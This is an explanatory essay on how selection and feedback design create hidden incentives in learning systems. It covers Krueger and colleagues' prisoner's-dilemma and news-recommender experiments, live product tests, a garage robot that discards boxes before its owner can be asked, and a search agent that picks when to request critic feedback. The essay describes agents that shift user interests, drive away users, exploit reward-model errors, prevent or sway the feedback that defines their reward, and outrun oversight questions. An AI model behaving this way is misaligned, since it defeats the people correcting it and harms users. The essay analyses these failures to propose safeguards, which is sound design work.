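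Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments on this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it given enough training. One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
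|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point immediately but loses it a full point on the next step. The agent trains only on its immediate reward, so it should always defect. In this test, cooperating represents any action that gives up reward now to create better conditions later, such as spending time making a user easier to please.

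The agents almost never cooperated when they trained alone. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperators. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the outer loop had not changed their immediate objective.

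Q-learning can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it tends to see high rewards when it cooperates again. Uesato and colleagues' uncorrected Q-learner made a similar mistake about the button that inflated its ratings.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit their influence on users. The simulation assumed that recommendations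 change people, so it shows how selection acts on such an effect but not how large the effect is in reality.

### Outer loops in product development

Product teams run a similar outer loop when they choose designs by live tests. In Nie and colleagues' reinforcement-learning stage, the model improves one reply at a time to a fixed conversation, so it gets no credit for influencing later conversations. But the team compares versions by how much people use them over seven days. For example, it switched to a different training algorithm because the new one increased engagement breadth, the average share of days on which people used the product, by 1.52%. A design that made users more dependent within a week would do well in such a test, even if nobody intended it. The team can't use the engagement figures to tell such a design from one that people simply enjoy more.

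Choosing versions by learned reward instead has its own problems. On user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. Engagement depth then fell by 2.9% in the live test. The win rate on internal traffic had been only 43.7%, a warning that the new version was exploiting errors in the reward model. Nie and colleagues now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a danger sign. Live tests can therefore catch errors in the reward model, but they also let the policy's influence on users affect which design is chosen.

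Krueger and colleagues propose a repair called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment more rewarding, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the change. Context swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly its original level in most settings, but cooperation remained as high as 20% in one. The method did not work well in the news simulation. In a real product, it would mean moving groups of users between versions, and those users would carry earlier influence with them.

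Designers can also choose acquisition functions by how well the resulting reward models predict a fixed set of new answers. In the example with ten functions, the test would include both parents' answers. A model trained only on the mother's answer predicts hers correctly and the father's incorrectly, and a model trained only on the father's does the reverse. Every function gets the same score, so the test doesn't favour banking. The new answers must come from people the system has not influenced, and the designer needs to collect more from time to time, because repeated selection on the same test eventually favours functions that scored well by luck.

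### Completion: questions that come too late

Suppose a robot is clearing out a garage, and at noon the selector will ask the owner whether some old boxes are rubbish. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are and −10 if they aren't, while leaving them is worth 0. The reward model currently gives a 70% chance that they are rubbish, and it learns only from the owner's answers.

The robot may have information that its reward model lacks. If it has seen family photographs in the boxes, it may think there is only a 10% chance that the owner will say "rubbish". The table gives the value of each plan to a standard agent, which scores plans by the reward function it will hold at the end.

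| Chance the robot gives to the answer "rubbish" | Clear the boxes now and prevent the question | Clear them now, with the question still asked at noon | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 4 | −8 | 1 |

If the question is dropped once the job is finished, the robot that expects an unfavorable answer will throw the boxes away before noon, for the same reason that the agent took the money without asking either parent. Everitt and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which an agent prevents its user from giving feedback so that it can keep exploiting a faulty reward function.

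One repair is to ask every question even after the task is over, and to include the answers in the final score. The third column shows that both robots would then prefer to wait. This has three weaknesses:

- It doesn't affect a current-reward agent, which values clearing the boxes at 4 now or later and will act before noon if waiting has any cost.
- A late answer can't bring the boxes back. It corrects the reward model only for the next garage.
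- A robot that has already thrown the boxes away gains 20 points if the owner says "rubbish" instead of "keep". Making sure that the question comes therefore gives the robot more reason to influence the answer.

Designers can instead block irreversible actions and keep the episode from ending until the selector has finished. But they have to recognize in advance which actions are irreversible, and a long schedule of questions could delay the work considerably.

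A query selector that asks only current users also misses the answers of people who have left. A recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Engagement depth has the same problem because it leaves out people who don't use the product. Suppose 50 people use a chat service for 10 minutes each and another 50 for 2 minutes each, for an average of 6. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 10. Nie and colleagues also measure breadth, which would show the loss because it counts everyone assigned to the test. A reward learner needs a similar safeguard, such as a commitment to contact everyone on a list of respondents drawn up at the start, although people who have left may refuse to answer.

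### A search agent that decides when to ask

Liu and colleagues' search agent decides for itself when to request feedback, which would violate the first and fourth conditions if that feedback defined its reward. At any point in a search, it can ask the critic to review its progress and suggest the next step. It then continues with the advice in view. Its reward for attempt $i$ at a question is

$$R_i = r_i + \beta\, C_i\, u - \gamma \max(n_i - 1,\, 0)$$

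where $r_i$ is 1 if the final answer matches a fixed answer key and 0 otherwise, $C_i$ is 1 if the agent asked for feedback at all, and $n_i$ is the number of requests. The quantity $u$ is the success rate of the attempts that asked for feedback minus the success rate of those that didn't, for the same question. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the bonus and of the penalty for repeated requests.

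Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and asks for feedback in four of them. Three of those four succeed, but only one of the other four does. Then $u = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and each attempt with feedback receives an extra reward of $0.5\beta$. If attempts with feedback succeeded less often than the others, $u$ would be negative and asking would reduce the reward. The comparison understates how useful feedback is because the agent tends to ask after a search has already gone wrong.

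The model trained with the full method answered an average of 52.5% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.7% when trained on correct answers alone. The share of answers containing unsupported claims fell from 17.6% to 12.6%. Feedback can help or delay the agent's search for the right answer, but it can't change which answer is right.

If the critic's verdict replaced the answer key, the agent's freedom to ask would become dangerous. Suppose the critic approves 90% of attempts that consult it and 50% of those that don't, and the two groups are equally accurate. Then $u$ would be about 0 with the answer key but 0.4 with the critic's verdicts, so training on the verdicts would reward the agent for asking even though its answers were no better.

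The other conditions would also fail. The critic reads the agent's own record of the search, so the agent could influence the critic's verdict. Because the two share weights, training the agent would also change the critic. The critic learns to prefer advice from successful attempts over advice from similar failed ones. If its own approval defined success, it would learn to give whatever advice led to that approval.

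Replacing the critic with a person would solve the problem of shared weights, but the agent would still choose when to ask and what the person sees. A designer can keep the benefits of requested feedback by separating help from reward. The agent may ask one group of people for help at any time, while answers from another group, collected on a schedule the agent can't affect, define its reward.
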